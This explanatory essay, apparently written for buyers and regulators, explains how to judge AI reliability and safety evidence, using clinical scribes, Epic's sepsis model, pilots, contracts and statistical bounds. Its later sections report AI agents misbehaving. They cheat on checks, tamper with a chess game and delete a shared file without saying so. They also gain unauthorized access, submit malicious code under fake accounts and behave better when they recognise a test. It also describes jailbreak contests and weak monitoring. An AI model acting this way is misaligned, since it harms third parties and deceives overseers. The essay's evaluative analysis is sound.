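*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* measures consistency by running each task five times and averaging (2*p* − 1)² over the tasks, where *p* is the agent's success rate on a task. With enough runs, the scattered agent above would score 0.64 and the concentrated one 1. An agent that always failed would also score 1, so a buyer needs the success rate too. Consistency was low for all 15 models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Many models did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning, although most handled simulated technical faults well. Tenants describe the same problem in many ways, so the association should include rewordings in its repeat runs.

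For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents 60,000 times on SWE-bench Verified. Each agent attempted all 500 tasks ten times, and its best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average run, 52.9% at least once in five runs and 15.5% all five times. A better agent's figures were 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1%. Turning off the randomness in how a model chooses its words did not remove the variation. The agents used open models well behind today's leaders, but the best agent on CoworkerBench had a similar gap in November.

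Real agents seem to have both kinds of failure. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent attempted 87 tasks five times each. It passed 24 at least once but only 12 every time. Its score on the typical task hardly changed between runs. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analysis, found failures that recur on one type of task. Eleven of 13 agents had no task of that type on which they got every decision right in all three attempts.

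Barres and colleagues found one such weak spot in office work. On average, agents passed 92.8% of the checks on technical work but only 61.3% of those that called for discretion or fairness. More reasoning cut failures to act by 30% but failures to hold back by only 10%. A buyer whose agent promises customers things it shouldn't may therefore gain little by paying for more computing.

Sometimes the buyer's instructions cause the inconsistency. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* reports that the share of tasks a GPT-5 agent solved in all three attempts rose from 45% to 58% after ambiguous tasks were rewritten to state what counted as success.

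### Changing the tester

AI scribes listen to a medical consultation and draft the clinical note. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and got 565 notes. An AI model flagged possible errors, and two models from different companies tried to refute each one. At least one error survived this check in 31.3% of the notes. Two of the scribes described physical examinations in notes on telephone consultations.

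Human reviewers supported the count. A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 sampled errors, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 in another sample. The scribes had no access to patient records, which might have prevented some errors, but the rate was still 24.8% after excluding invented identities and dates. Fox and colleagues also cite a scribe vendor's comparison, which found invented content in 31% of the vendor's AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes.

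The rate also depended heavily on the marking rule. Fox and colleagues reviewed a fifth of the notes again, changing only the instruction to the reviewing model. The strict instruction confirmed 9.3% of the proposed errors and the lenient one 79.0%. The share of those notes with a confirmed failure ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the instruction. A second tester should therefore apply the original marking rule first. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a different score is due to the scribe or the rule.

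### Epic's sepsis model

Epic, which makes hospital record software, released a model in 2018 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported that the model gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't 76% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays at the university's hospital and found an accuracy of 63%. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

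Epic replied that the researchers had used a hypothetical configuration with a low alert threshold and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do first. It added that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed (Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). Tuning might have helped, and the threshold affects the numbers of alerts and missed cases. But the threshold can't explain the 63%, which summarizes performance over every possible threshold.

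The researchers also defined success differently from Epic. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing records and dated each one from when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores generated after the intervention. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was not the clinically useful one.

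University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a follow-up on 77,000 patients at the same hospital. It gives the model's accuracy as 87% over the whole stay, 62% before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The model and the hospital were the same in each case, so timing alone can produce a gap as large as the one between Epic's figures and Michigan's. The researchers suspect that the model was partly detecting the doctors' own suspicions of sepsis.

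Performance also varied by hospital. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can tune on their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems and found an accuracy of 82% to 92%. Epic had reported 83% to 86%, so this time the results supported its claim. The old version scored 65% to 84% on the same patients.

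Each hospital still needs its own test. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the alert threshold at 14 out of 100 and another at 37. At those settings, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. In August 2025, Epic said 95 organizations used the new version and more than 100 still used the old one.

Other commercial products lose some accuracy in ordinary use. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a review of many studies, found that commercial systems for spotting bleeding in the brain caught about 8% fewer cases in real clinics than in controlled studies. Its figures imply that the systems would miss about 13 bleeds in 100 in clinics, compared with about five in controlled studies.

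### Running a pilot

A pilot tests a system on live work for a limited time, so it can reveal problems that past cases can't, such as tenants who argue with the agent. The association could run one for 12 weeks as follows.

1. Fix the version. The vendor names the version and settings in writing and leaves them alone until the end. If a fault forces a change, the association starts counting again from that day.

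2. Create a comparison group. A random half of new requests goes to the agent and the rest to the clerks, which gives each about 1,385 requests. If the agent gets 92% right and the clerks 88%, the standard error of the gap is about 1.1 points, so the difference is clear. Comparing the agent's spring with the clerks' winter would credit the agent with better weather.

3. Measure the outcome independently. The plumber or electrician records what the job needed, without knowing who booked it. The agent's own record of completed requests shouldn't count. Wong and colleagues faced a related problem, since an alert can prompt doctors to order the tests and antibiotics that their definition of sepsis relied on, which could make the model look more accurate.

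4. Agree on a stopping rule. The agent will receive about 28 emergencies, and the association could end the pilot at the fourth one it mishandles. An agent that mishandles 20% of emergencies would reach that limit 84% of the time, but one that mishandles 5% would do so only about 5% of the time. A clerk should also read each of the agent's requests as it arrives, record the agent's decision and then correct any mistake before it endangers a tenant.

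5. Set an end date. If the agent and the clerks were equally good, a single comparison at the end would show a statistically clear difference 5% of the time. If the association instead checked every week and stopped at the first clear difference, it would find a false one about a fifth of the time.

A comparison group can't always correct for users changing their behaviour. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions of the sepsis model silently, with nobody acting on the scores, but the hospitals depended on the alerts. The association could run its system silently for a week or two before the pilot, since its clerks can carry on as usual.

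Pilots also tend to make a vendor's system look better than it is. The vendor's best engineers may watch the system daily and fix small problems before anyone complains, then move to the next prospect after the sale. The association should log every hour of this help and, during the last four weeks of the pilot, allow only the support included in the contract. If the success rate then falls, the earlier results were partly due to the engineers' extra help.

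A pilot can also overstate savings if it relies on volunteers. Suppose three of the association's 12 clerks volunteer to work with the agent and save two hours a day each, while the other nine would save half an hour each. Projecting the volunteers' results to all 12 clerks gives a saving of 24 hours a day, but the actual saving would be 10.5 hours. The association should pick the clerks at random and include those who stop using the agent in the results.

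### How a guarantee screens vendors

After a good pilot, the association can ask the vendor to share the cost of failures. That agreement would be expensive for a vendor that knows its product often fails, so a vendor's willingness to sign is some evidence that its product is reliable.

Suppose one vendor's agent succeeds on 92% of requests and another's on 70%, and both vendors spend $1 to process each request. The table shows each vendor's average profit per request under different contracts.

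| Contract | 92% vendor | 70% vendor |
|---|---|---|
| $2.40 for every request | $1.40 | $1.40 |
| $2.61 for each success, nothing for a failure | $1.40 | $0.83 |
| $4 for every request, minus $20 for each failure | $1.40 | −$3.00 |

The association pays the better vendor $2.40 on average under all three contracts. Over 12,000 requests a year, the better vendor would earn $16,800 under the penalty contract, and the weaker one would lose $36,000. The weaker vendor still makes a profit when it is paid only for successes, so that contract doesn't screen it out.

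In general, a vendor breaks even on the penalty contract at a success rate of

1 − (fee − running cost)/penalty,

which here is 1 − 3/20, or 85%. The association can therefore choose a fee and penalty that make the contract unprofitable below the success rate it needs. It doesn't need to know the vendor's costs exactly. If the running cost were $2, the break-even rate would be 90%, and the 92% vendor would still sign.

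The guarantee also gives the vendor a reason to maintain quality after the sale. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) warns that a provider may secretly switch to a cheaper model, which is hard to detect from the answers alone. If the switch saves the vendor 60 cents a request but lowers its success rate from 92% to 88%, the vendor profits under a flat fee. Under the penalty contract, it pays on average 80 cents more per request in penalties, so it loses 20 cents a request by switching.

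### Where payment by results fails

A guarantee screens out only vendors that know their product is weak. An honest vendor that overestimates its product, as the winners of competitive bids often do, will sign one and then lose money. The association should therefore run its own test as well as require a guarantee.

The two sides may also disagree about what counts as a failure. If a clinic charged a scribe vendor for every faulty note, the vendor might owe for 28 of every 100 notes under one standard that Fox and colleagues tried, and for 97 under another. The contract should include the marking rule, sample cases with agreed answers, and the name of an outsider who will settle disputes.

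Customer service already has such arguments. Intercom charges $0.99 each time its agent, Fin, resolves a conversation. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* explains that this includes "assumed" resolutions, where the customer gets an answer and leaves without asking for more help, even if frustrated. Intercom removes the charge if the customer returns to the conversation, and it doesn't charge when Fin passes a frustrated customer to a person. In the forum thread *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, a customer complains that Intercom also credits Fin with conversations that staff finished.

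The definition is public, so a buyer can work out what it is paying for. Suppose a buyer pays $594 for the 600 resolutions Fin records in a month, then phones a random sample of the customers involved and finds that a fifth of them still had their problem. The buyer is paying about $1.24 for each real resolution, which may still be cheap.

A vendor can also raise the measured result without doing better work. If the association pays for sending the right trade, an agent could send both a plumber and an electrician to every leak. If requests that the agent passes to a clerk are excluded from the count, the agent could pass on every difficult one. The association should count unnecessary visits as failures and limit how many requests the agent may pass on.

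Penalties don't work if nobody claims them. Golding studies warranties that some customers never claim on in *Warranties as Signals of Product Quality*, a US Federal Trade Commission paper. In the example above, if the association claimed for only half of the failures, the 70% vendor would break even and might sign, so the association should deduct penalties automatically. If checking every request costs too much, it can check a random tenth and charge $200 for each failure it finds, which comes to the same amount on average.

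Some vendors are too small to pay the penalties. The 70% vendor would owe $72,000 a year in penalties and earn $48,000 in fees, but a start-up with no savings might sign anyway because bankruptcy limits what it can lose. The association can hold back each month's fee until it has measured the results, and cap the penalties at that fee. The 70% vendor would then earn nothing and still lose its $1 running cost on each request. The cap would also mean that a good young company could survive one terrible week.

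Small buyers may find it hard to get such terms. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) notes that several large providers now promote payment by results, but warns that if a few companies come to dominate the market, only powerful customers may be able to negotiate it. Performance contracts designed for a fixed period can also have the opposite of their intended effect when the service has no set end, according to *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026). If a vendor won't accept any penalty, the association can still ask for a short contract that it may leave whenever the measured success rate falls below an agreed level.

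### Retesting after updates

A test result applies only to the version tested, and a buyer may not know when that version changes. None of the three scribe products provided a version identifier, so Fox and colleagues could only date their results. The Open Contracting Partnership advises that public buyers get vendors to commit to being open about changes, and that the contract include a procedure for rolling back to an earlier version.

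Refusing all updates would be a mistake, as the hospitals still using Epic's first sepsis model show. But a change meant to help can do harm. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, researchers removed the randomness from three agents' choice of words. Two then solved about 20 more tasks consistently, on balance, while the third solved 20 fewer.

The association should ask the vendor to keep the old version running for 30 days after each update. It can then put 200 recent requests through both versions, three times each, and count the requests that each version gets right every time. If *b* is the number that only the new version gets right every time and *c* the number that only the old one does, the study's test for a real change is

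(*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*).

A result above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. If the new version gains 6 requests and loses 18, the result is 144/24, or 6, and the association should ask for the old version back. If it gains 9 and loses 13, the result is only 0.7, which could easily be luck.

For frequent small updates, the association could start with 50 requests and run the full test only if something looks wrong. It should still test emergencies separately every time.

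The association also needs to retest after making changes of its own. When the researchers made cosmetic changes to the computer environment, the share of tasks that a Claude agent solved on all three attempts fell from 61% to 56%. A redesigned booking screen could have a similar effect, even if the vendor has changed nothing.

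## Judging demonstrations of safety

Safety claims are often harder to check than most capability claims because they concern rare failures rather than a system's usual behaviour. The housing association can measure how often its agent books the right trade, because it has thousands of requests to test it on, but it will have more trouble checking a vendor's assurance that the agent never tells a tenant with a gas leak to wait until Monday.

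If the agent sends one such message and someone confirms it in the log, the association knows that this failure can happen, however good the vendor's demonstrations looked. It learns much less from a clean demonstration. An agent that fails 1% of the time would pass one demonstration 99% of the time, and 20 in a row 82% of the time.

### How many clean trials it takes

Suppose a system fails at a rate *p*, and the buyer runs *n* independent trials drawn from the work the system will really do. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

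(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

| Trials with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a year at that rate, in 12,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 1,670 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 354 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 119 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 36 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 12 |

To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in 1,000 requests, a vendor needs about 3,000 clean trials. With one failure in *n* trials, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the vendor needs about 4,700 trials in total with no second failure. It can't restart the count until it gets a clean run, because a system that fails once in 1,000 requests has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 trials without a failure, but a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten runs.

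People often take too much comfort from a short record without failures. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before the 1986 disaster, and that this record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. Nine successful flights are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%. Even counting all 24 earlier shuttle flights, the rate could have been as high as about 12%.

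The association has the same problem with emergencies. If the agent handles all 50 emergencies in the test correctly, the bound is 5.8%, or about 14 mishandled emergencies a year. Collecting 3,000 real emergencies would take more than 12 years. The association would do better to rely less on the agent, for example by using a word filter to send every message that mentions gas or smoke straight to a clerk. If the agent and the filter each miss 5% of emergencies, together they would miss only 0.25%, provided their mistakes are independent. They may not be, since both could miss a message that mentions only "a funny smell".

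### When the trials no longer represent the work

The 3/*n* bound applies only to conditions like those in the trials. Challenger's last launch was in colder weather than any earlier shuttle launch, so even a long record of warm launches would have been poor evidence about its safety.

A change of use can have a similar effect on an AI agent. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on cheating to pass an automatic check, with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A buyer who planned to use a team of 20 agents would therefore learn little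 about the risk from a vendor's 3,000 clean trials of one agent working alone.

A low average success rate for attacks is a poor guide to what the best attacker can do, because attackers look for inputs that make a model fail and then reuse them. Gray Swan, a company that tests the safety and security of AI models, runs public contests in which people try to get past models' safeguards. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 5.7 million attempts by 4,508 people. Only 2.8% of the attempts succeeded, but 1,179 people succeeded at least once, and they averaged 133 successes each. If every attempt had carried the same 2.8% chance, almost anyone who made the average number of attempts, about 1,260, would have succeeded, so skill and persistence evidently matter a lot.

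A safeguard that stops most single attempts can still fail against repeated ones. In Gray Swan's test of safeguards against chemical misuse, a single attack on GPT-6.2 Astra had a 1.4% chance of success. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. A buyer should therefore ask how many tries the attackers had, who they were, and whether they could change their approach after each failure.

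### How safety evidence gets curated

A vendor can curate safety evidence in the same ways as other evidence. The simplest way is to choose an easy test. A chatbot that refuses 500 blunt requests for something dangerous may still comply with a more carefully worded one. A test can also measure the wrong thing. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found that many benchmarks meant to measure harmlessness mostly reflected a model's general capability. On such a benchmark, a vendor's new model could look safer than the old one just because it is more capable.

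A vendor can also test a favourable version of its system, as Meta did for its Llama 4 ranking. Or safeguards may run in the test but not everywhere people use the system. Anthropic has filters, separate from the model, that are meant to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap, ending in April 2026, in which those filters did not run on contractors' chats. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its own report, and deserves credit for doing so. A test of the filtered model would have been accurate but would not have covered those 133 million chats. The buyer should ask for a list of every way of accessing the system and the safeguards that run on each.

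Finally, a vendor can leave out incidents without intending to hide them. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, it had found three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. The company came across those transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, the outside evaluator. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. In July, Anthropic could truthfully say it knew of three incidents, but a buyer would also have needed to know which transcripts the company had searched.

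Companies also choose how to describe an incident. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress these incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", a statement it later walked back. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed the company could have handled this better. The misconfiguration explains how Claude reached the open internet after testers told it that it was in a simulation without access, but it doesn't explain everything Claude did there.

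### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

When a vendor holds most of the evidence, an outside reviewer can check whether the public part is representative. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer didn't intend) is low. The company had called the risk "very low" in February. The report claims, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that expected harm from known misalignment is low. It also lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

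In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), tended to agree that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

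The reason a model is judged safe matters as much as the judgment itself. If the reason is that the model isn't capable enough to do great harm, the argument weakens as models become more capable. A buyer can't assume that a "low" risk rating applies to next year's product without checking whether the reason still holds.

Jurkovic and colleagues, who describe their review as "relatively lightweight", worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. It contained examples that the public version left out, and these made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A company may have good reasons to withhold examples of its monitoring failing, but readers of the public version still got too favourable an impression, just as they would have if the company had picked the examples to give that impression.

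Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

#### What more access bought

METR had much more access for its next reviews, published on November 5, which covered Anthropic's use of AI to speed up AI research. It saw a private version of the risk report and a large amount of other non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

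The public learned less from this access than METR did. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic says the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable for a company worried about a race, but the secrecy also protects its commercial lead. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and to say which of them depended on redacted evidence, so readers know which conclusions they can't fully check.

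In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators such as METR "ongoing, employee-like access", including to its training processes, and called this the key step in making safety commitments verifiable. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

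Gyges is right that a reviewer invited by the company lacks a regulator's powers. But such a reviewer can still improve the evidence if it sees the raw material. METR has published conclusions that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic, and the fourth cybersecurity incident came to light because Anthropic was preparing transcripts for METR.

Anyone relying on such a review should check what the reviewers saw, who paid them, whether the company could block publication, and whether any redaction affected the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states at the top that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, none of the companies' redactions was important to its conclusions.

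### Gray Swan's comparison of cheating

A buyer who can't get a review like METR's may turn to a public comparison. Gray Swan launched its tracker on December 1, 2026, with a benchmark of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The average cheating rate over 25 scenarios ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a range of 8.0% to 19.5% for Google's Gemini 4 models, well below the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a buyer should look up the exact model instead of relying on the company's name.

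The buyer should ask Gray Swan the same questions it would ask a vendor, starting with who chose the tasks. Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios and keep them private, so outsiders can't check whether the scenarios are fair or resemble the buyer's work.

The definition of cheating also matters. Gray Swan's definition covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one example, an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and didn't report it. Some people would call that carelessness rather than cheating. A buyer would want to avoid it either way, but a firm worried about faked test results should look at the scores for faking separately.

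Someone also has to decide whether the agent cheated in each run. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) warns that both human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable at this. It instead plants shortcuts in the tasks so that software can detect when an agent takes one. A buyer should ask Gray Swan how it judged the runs and how often its judges disagreed.

The test had too few runs to clearly separate Astra from Opus 5.5, although both clearly cheat much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, so each model had at least 125 runs. Astra's rate of 0.8% could be a single cheat in 125 runs, and by the 4.7/*n* rule its true rate could then be nearly 4%. The published interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. The 25 scenarios are also a small sample of the work an agent might do.

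Other tests have found very different rates of cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a July test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) cheated on cybersecurity tasks. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a study by the security company Dreadnode of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, where 37.1% of all passes involved cheating. An earlier audit by NIST had found cheating in 0.3% of logs from the same benchmark. Those logs include failed attempts as well as passes, but that can't explain a gap this large. In the Dreadnode study, the strictest warning against cheating cut the share of runs with cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. The rate a buyer sees will therefore depend on the tasks and instructions as well as on the model.

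A buyer should ask what the tester sells. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It is working on 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models appear in the rankings. Although these ties don't show bias, they are a reason to ask which ranked companies are customers and whether any of them saw results or scenarios before publication. Gray Swan publishes its data for each model and environment, so a buyer can check whether a model's average depends on a few environments unlike the buyer's own.

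A low cheating rate also doesn't make a model safe in other respects. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. A firm whose agent reads emails from strangers may care more about that ranking than about cheating rates.

### When the model recognises the test

All these tests assume that a system behaves the same way in the test as in ordinary use. That assumption is getting weaker. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in the system card (safety document) for GPT-6.2 Astra that the model showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

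A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. Suppose a model completes 3,000 trials without a failure, but it recognises 80% of them as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 600 trials are evidence about ordinary use, so the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. If the model recognises every trial, the result gives no upper bound.

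Nobody knows the true percentage, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Willison quotes the October 2025 system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic chose not to report full results from one set of tests because the model often wrote, in all three scenarios, that it was being tested. Anthropic expected that the model also recognised tests when it didn't say so. Leaving out results and explaining why is better than publishing a good score that the company doesn't trust.

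A model's awareness that it is being tested doesn't prove that it would otherwise behave badly. In a repeat of one AISI test, newer Claude models behaved better than Claude Mythos 5 and also remarked more often that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement. Both may have contributed.

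The practical answer for a buyer is to gather evidence from ordinary work. The association's test already uses real requests, and after the purchase a clerk can check a random sample of live conversations every month. If the clerk checks 250 a month for a year and finds no problems, the association will have its 3,000 trials under the conditions it cares about.

### Discounting alarming demonstrations

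Researchers, journalists and companies that sell security products also choose what to show, and a frightening result attracts more attention than a dull one. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at AISI, makes a related criticism of research on AI "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. The paper compares this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language, which relied too heavily on anecdotes and too readily credited the animals with human traits. For example, the chimpanzee Washoe signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. She may have invented a name for it, or signed about the water and then the bird. Nobody could tell without a record of all her other combinations, including the meaningless ones.

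Researchers who publish alarming cases can fairly reply that people often learn what is worth counting from anecdotes, and that waiting for a firm rate could be dangerous if the failure is serious. The best reply, though, is to count how often the failure happens. Vaid's experiments were preregistered, meaning the plan was recorded beforehand, and they compared agents that had seen a cheat with agents that had not. That answers much of the complaint about anecdotes, at least for cheating, though cheating on a task is very different from having a hidden plan.

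Even a carefully counted result may come from unusual conditions. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) recounts an experiment in which Palisade Research told AI models to beat a chess program that they could not beat fairly. OpenAI's o3 tampered with the game in 88% of its runs, and the earlier o1-preview tried to in 36% of 123 runs. These rates apply to a task with no honest way to succeed. A buyer should ask how often its own agent will face such a task, which an impossible deadline or a missing file could create.

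The Mythos 5 case had more serious consequences. In AISI's test, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Scientific American's headline was that AI agents had gone "rogue" again. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21% (95% interval about 11% to 35%). These runs covered one kind of cybersecurity challenge, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off, so the rate doesn't predict how often a customer's coding assistant would take such actions.

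When AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the rate of attack did not fall. A buyer therefore cannot dismiss the case by assuming that the model thought the scenario was a game.

Testers often turn safeguards off to learn what a model could do if the safeguards failed. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that its results were obtained this way and don't reflect public deployment. A regulator worried about stolen models needs results like these, but a company choosing an assistant needs results from tests with the safeguards on.

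Collections of incidents don't record the total number of runs. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 reports of agents misbehaving, labeled "Reports, not verified events". An AI classifier rated 121 of them severe and nearly 80% negligible or minor. People rarely post about runs that went well, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from the collection, but it is still a useful list of things to test for.

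Knowing that a failure is possible can be enough to justify a cheap precaution. Suppose a buyer reads that someone's agent deleted the wrong records. If a clerk's approval costs $2 per deletion and a wrong deletion costs $500, approval pays for itself if the agent gets more than one in 250 deletions wrong. The buyer would need about 750 trial deletions without an error before it could safely drop the clerk.

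## What regulators can require

If a vendor won't share its full safety record, a buyer can only ask again or buy elsewhere, but a regulator can make the vendor report all its results. A regulator can also punish false claims, run or license tests, and approve a product in stages.

Congress added powers like these to US drug law one at a time, often after a disaster, as Henry and Ottaviani (2019) recount in *Research and the Approval Process*. A 1906 law introduced penalties for mislabelling medicines. In 1938, after a medicine containing a toxic solvent killed about 106 people, Congress made companies submit safety data before selling a drug. In 1962, after thalidomide caused thousands of severe birth defects abroad, Congress tightened control over drugs still in trials.

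### Making vendors report every result

Before a registered clinical trial begins, its researchers publicly record its design, who can take part, and the main outcome that will decide whether the treatment worked. This prevents them from measuring ten things and presenting whichever one improved.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large heart-disease trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published from 2000 on (8%). Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

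Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If their researchers had been free to pick the outcome afterwards, almost half the trials might have counted as successes, which is close to the earlier rate.

Registration may still not be the whole cause, because the comparison can't separate it from other changes around 2000. Ordinary heart care improved, which left new treatments less to add. The institute also took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, while outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin reject some other explanations, such as tougher comparison treatments, because about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods, but they make no causal claim. The 8% also isn't typical of all large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found a significant benefit on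 the main outcome in 33 of 120 very large trials, or 28%.

A register of AI tests would have to record the following before each test:

- the exact version of the system and the test setup
- the population of tasks, how many the tester will draw and by what method
- the number of runs per task, and whether the vendor may retry
- one main score, the marking rule and who will apply it
- the date by which the vendor must report

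Afterwards, the vendor would add the result and any departure from the plan, even if it had abandoned the test.

The main weakness of registration is that AI tests are cheap to run. Each of the heart trials cost more than $500,000 a year, so a company could hardly rehearse one in secret. An AI vendor could try 50 versions on a known test overnight and register only the best one. The register should therefore supply fresh cases after the vendor has named its version, so that luck in rehearsal doesn't affect the registered result.

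A register also has to leave developers free to work. A company may run thousands of small tests a day, and registering them all would make the useful entries hard to find. A better rule would cover only scores that a vendor quotes in an advertisement, a bid or an application to a regulator. Government buyers could refuse to consider unregistered scores, much as medical journals helped enforce trial registration by refusing to publish trials that hadn't been registered in advance.

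### Punishing false claims

US agencies already use general laws against deception to challenge exaggerated claims about AI. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, concluded a case against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the tool was only 53% accurate on general text in independent testing, and that Workado had built it to classify academic writing. The order bars Workado from making such claims without reliable evidence and requires it to notify customers, but it included no fine.

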